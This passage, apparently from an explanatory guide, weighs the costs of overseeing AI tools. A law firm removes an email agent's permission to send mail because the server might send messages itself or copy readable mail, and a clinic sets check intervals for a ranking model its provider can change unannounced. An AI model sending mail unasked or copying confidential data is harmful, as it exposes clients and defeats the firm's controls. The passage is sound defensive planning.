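A law firm might need to go further and remove the tool's permission to send mail, so that the agent writes drafts and employees send them. At ten seconds per message, this would cost about $3,500 a year, or $3,300 more than the approvals. The extra protection would be worth paying for if it prevented more than that difference in losses each year, for example by stopping the server from sending messages by itself. The server could still copy any mail it was able to read, so the firm should not connect its most confidential folders.

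The clinic should monitor the ranking model, because restrictions cannot make its rankings correct and the provider can change it without notice. Based on the earlier figures, checking it every two days would bring the combined cost of checks and undetected changes to about $1,900 a year. Having a nurse read all 100 daily messages on arrival, at one minute each, would cost about $32,000 a year.

The nurse would also catch rare mistakes that the checks miss, although the chest-pain rule and the random sample of low-ranked messages would catch some. If the clinic expected more than about $30,000 of preventable harm a year to remain despite all these measures, having a nurse read everything would be the better choice. A clinic that does not want to put a price on harm to patients can instead set the longest delay it will accept and choose checks that meet that limit.

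Other changes would justify less monitoring. If the provider offered a fixed version, the clinic could run its probes mainly before each update, though it would still need the random sample to notice changes in its patients' messages. If nurses already looked through the inbox every hour and this cut the possible loss to $50 a day, the best interval between checks would be eight or nine days. If the clinic used the model only to sort newsletters, it could check every two months or wait for complaints.
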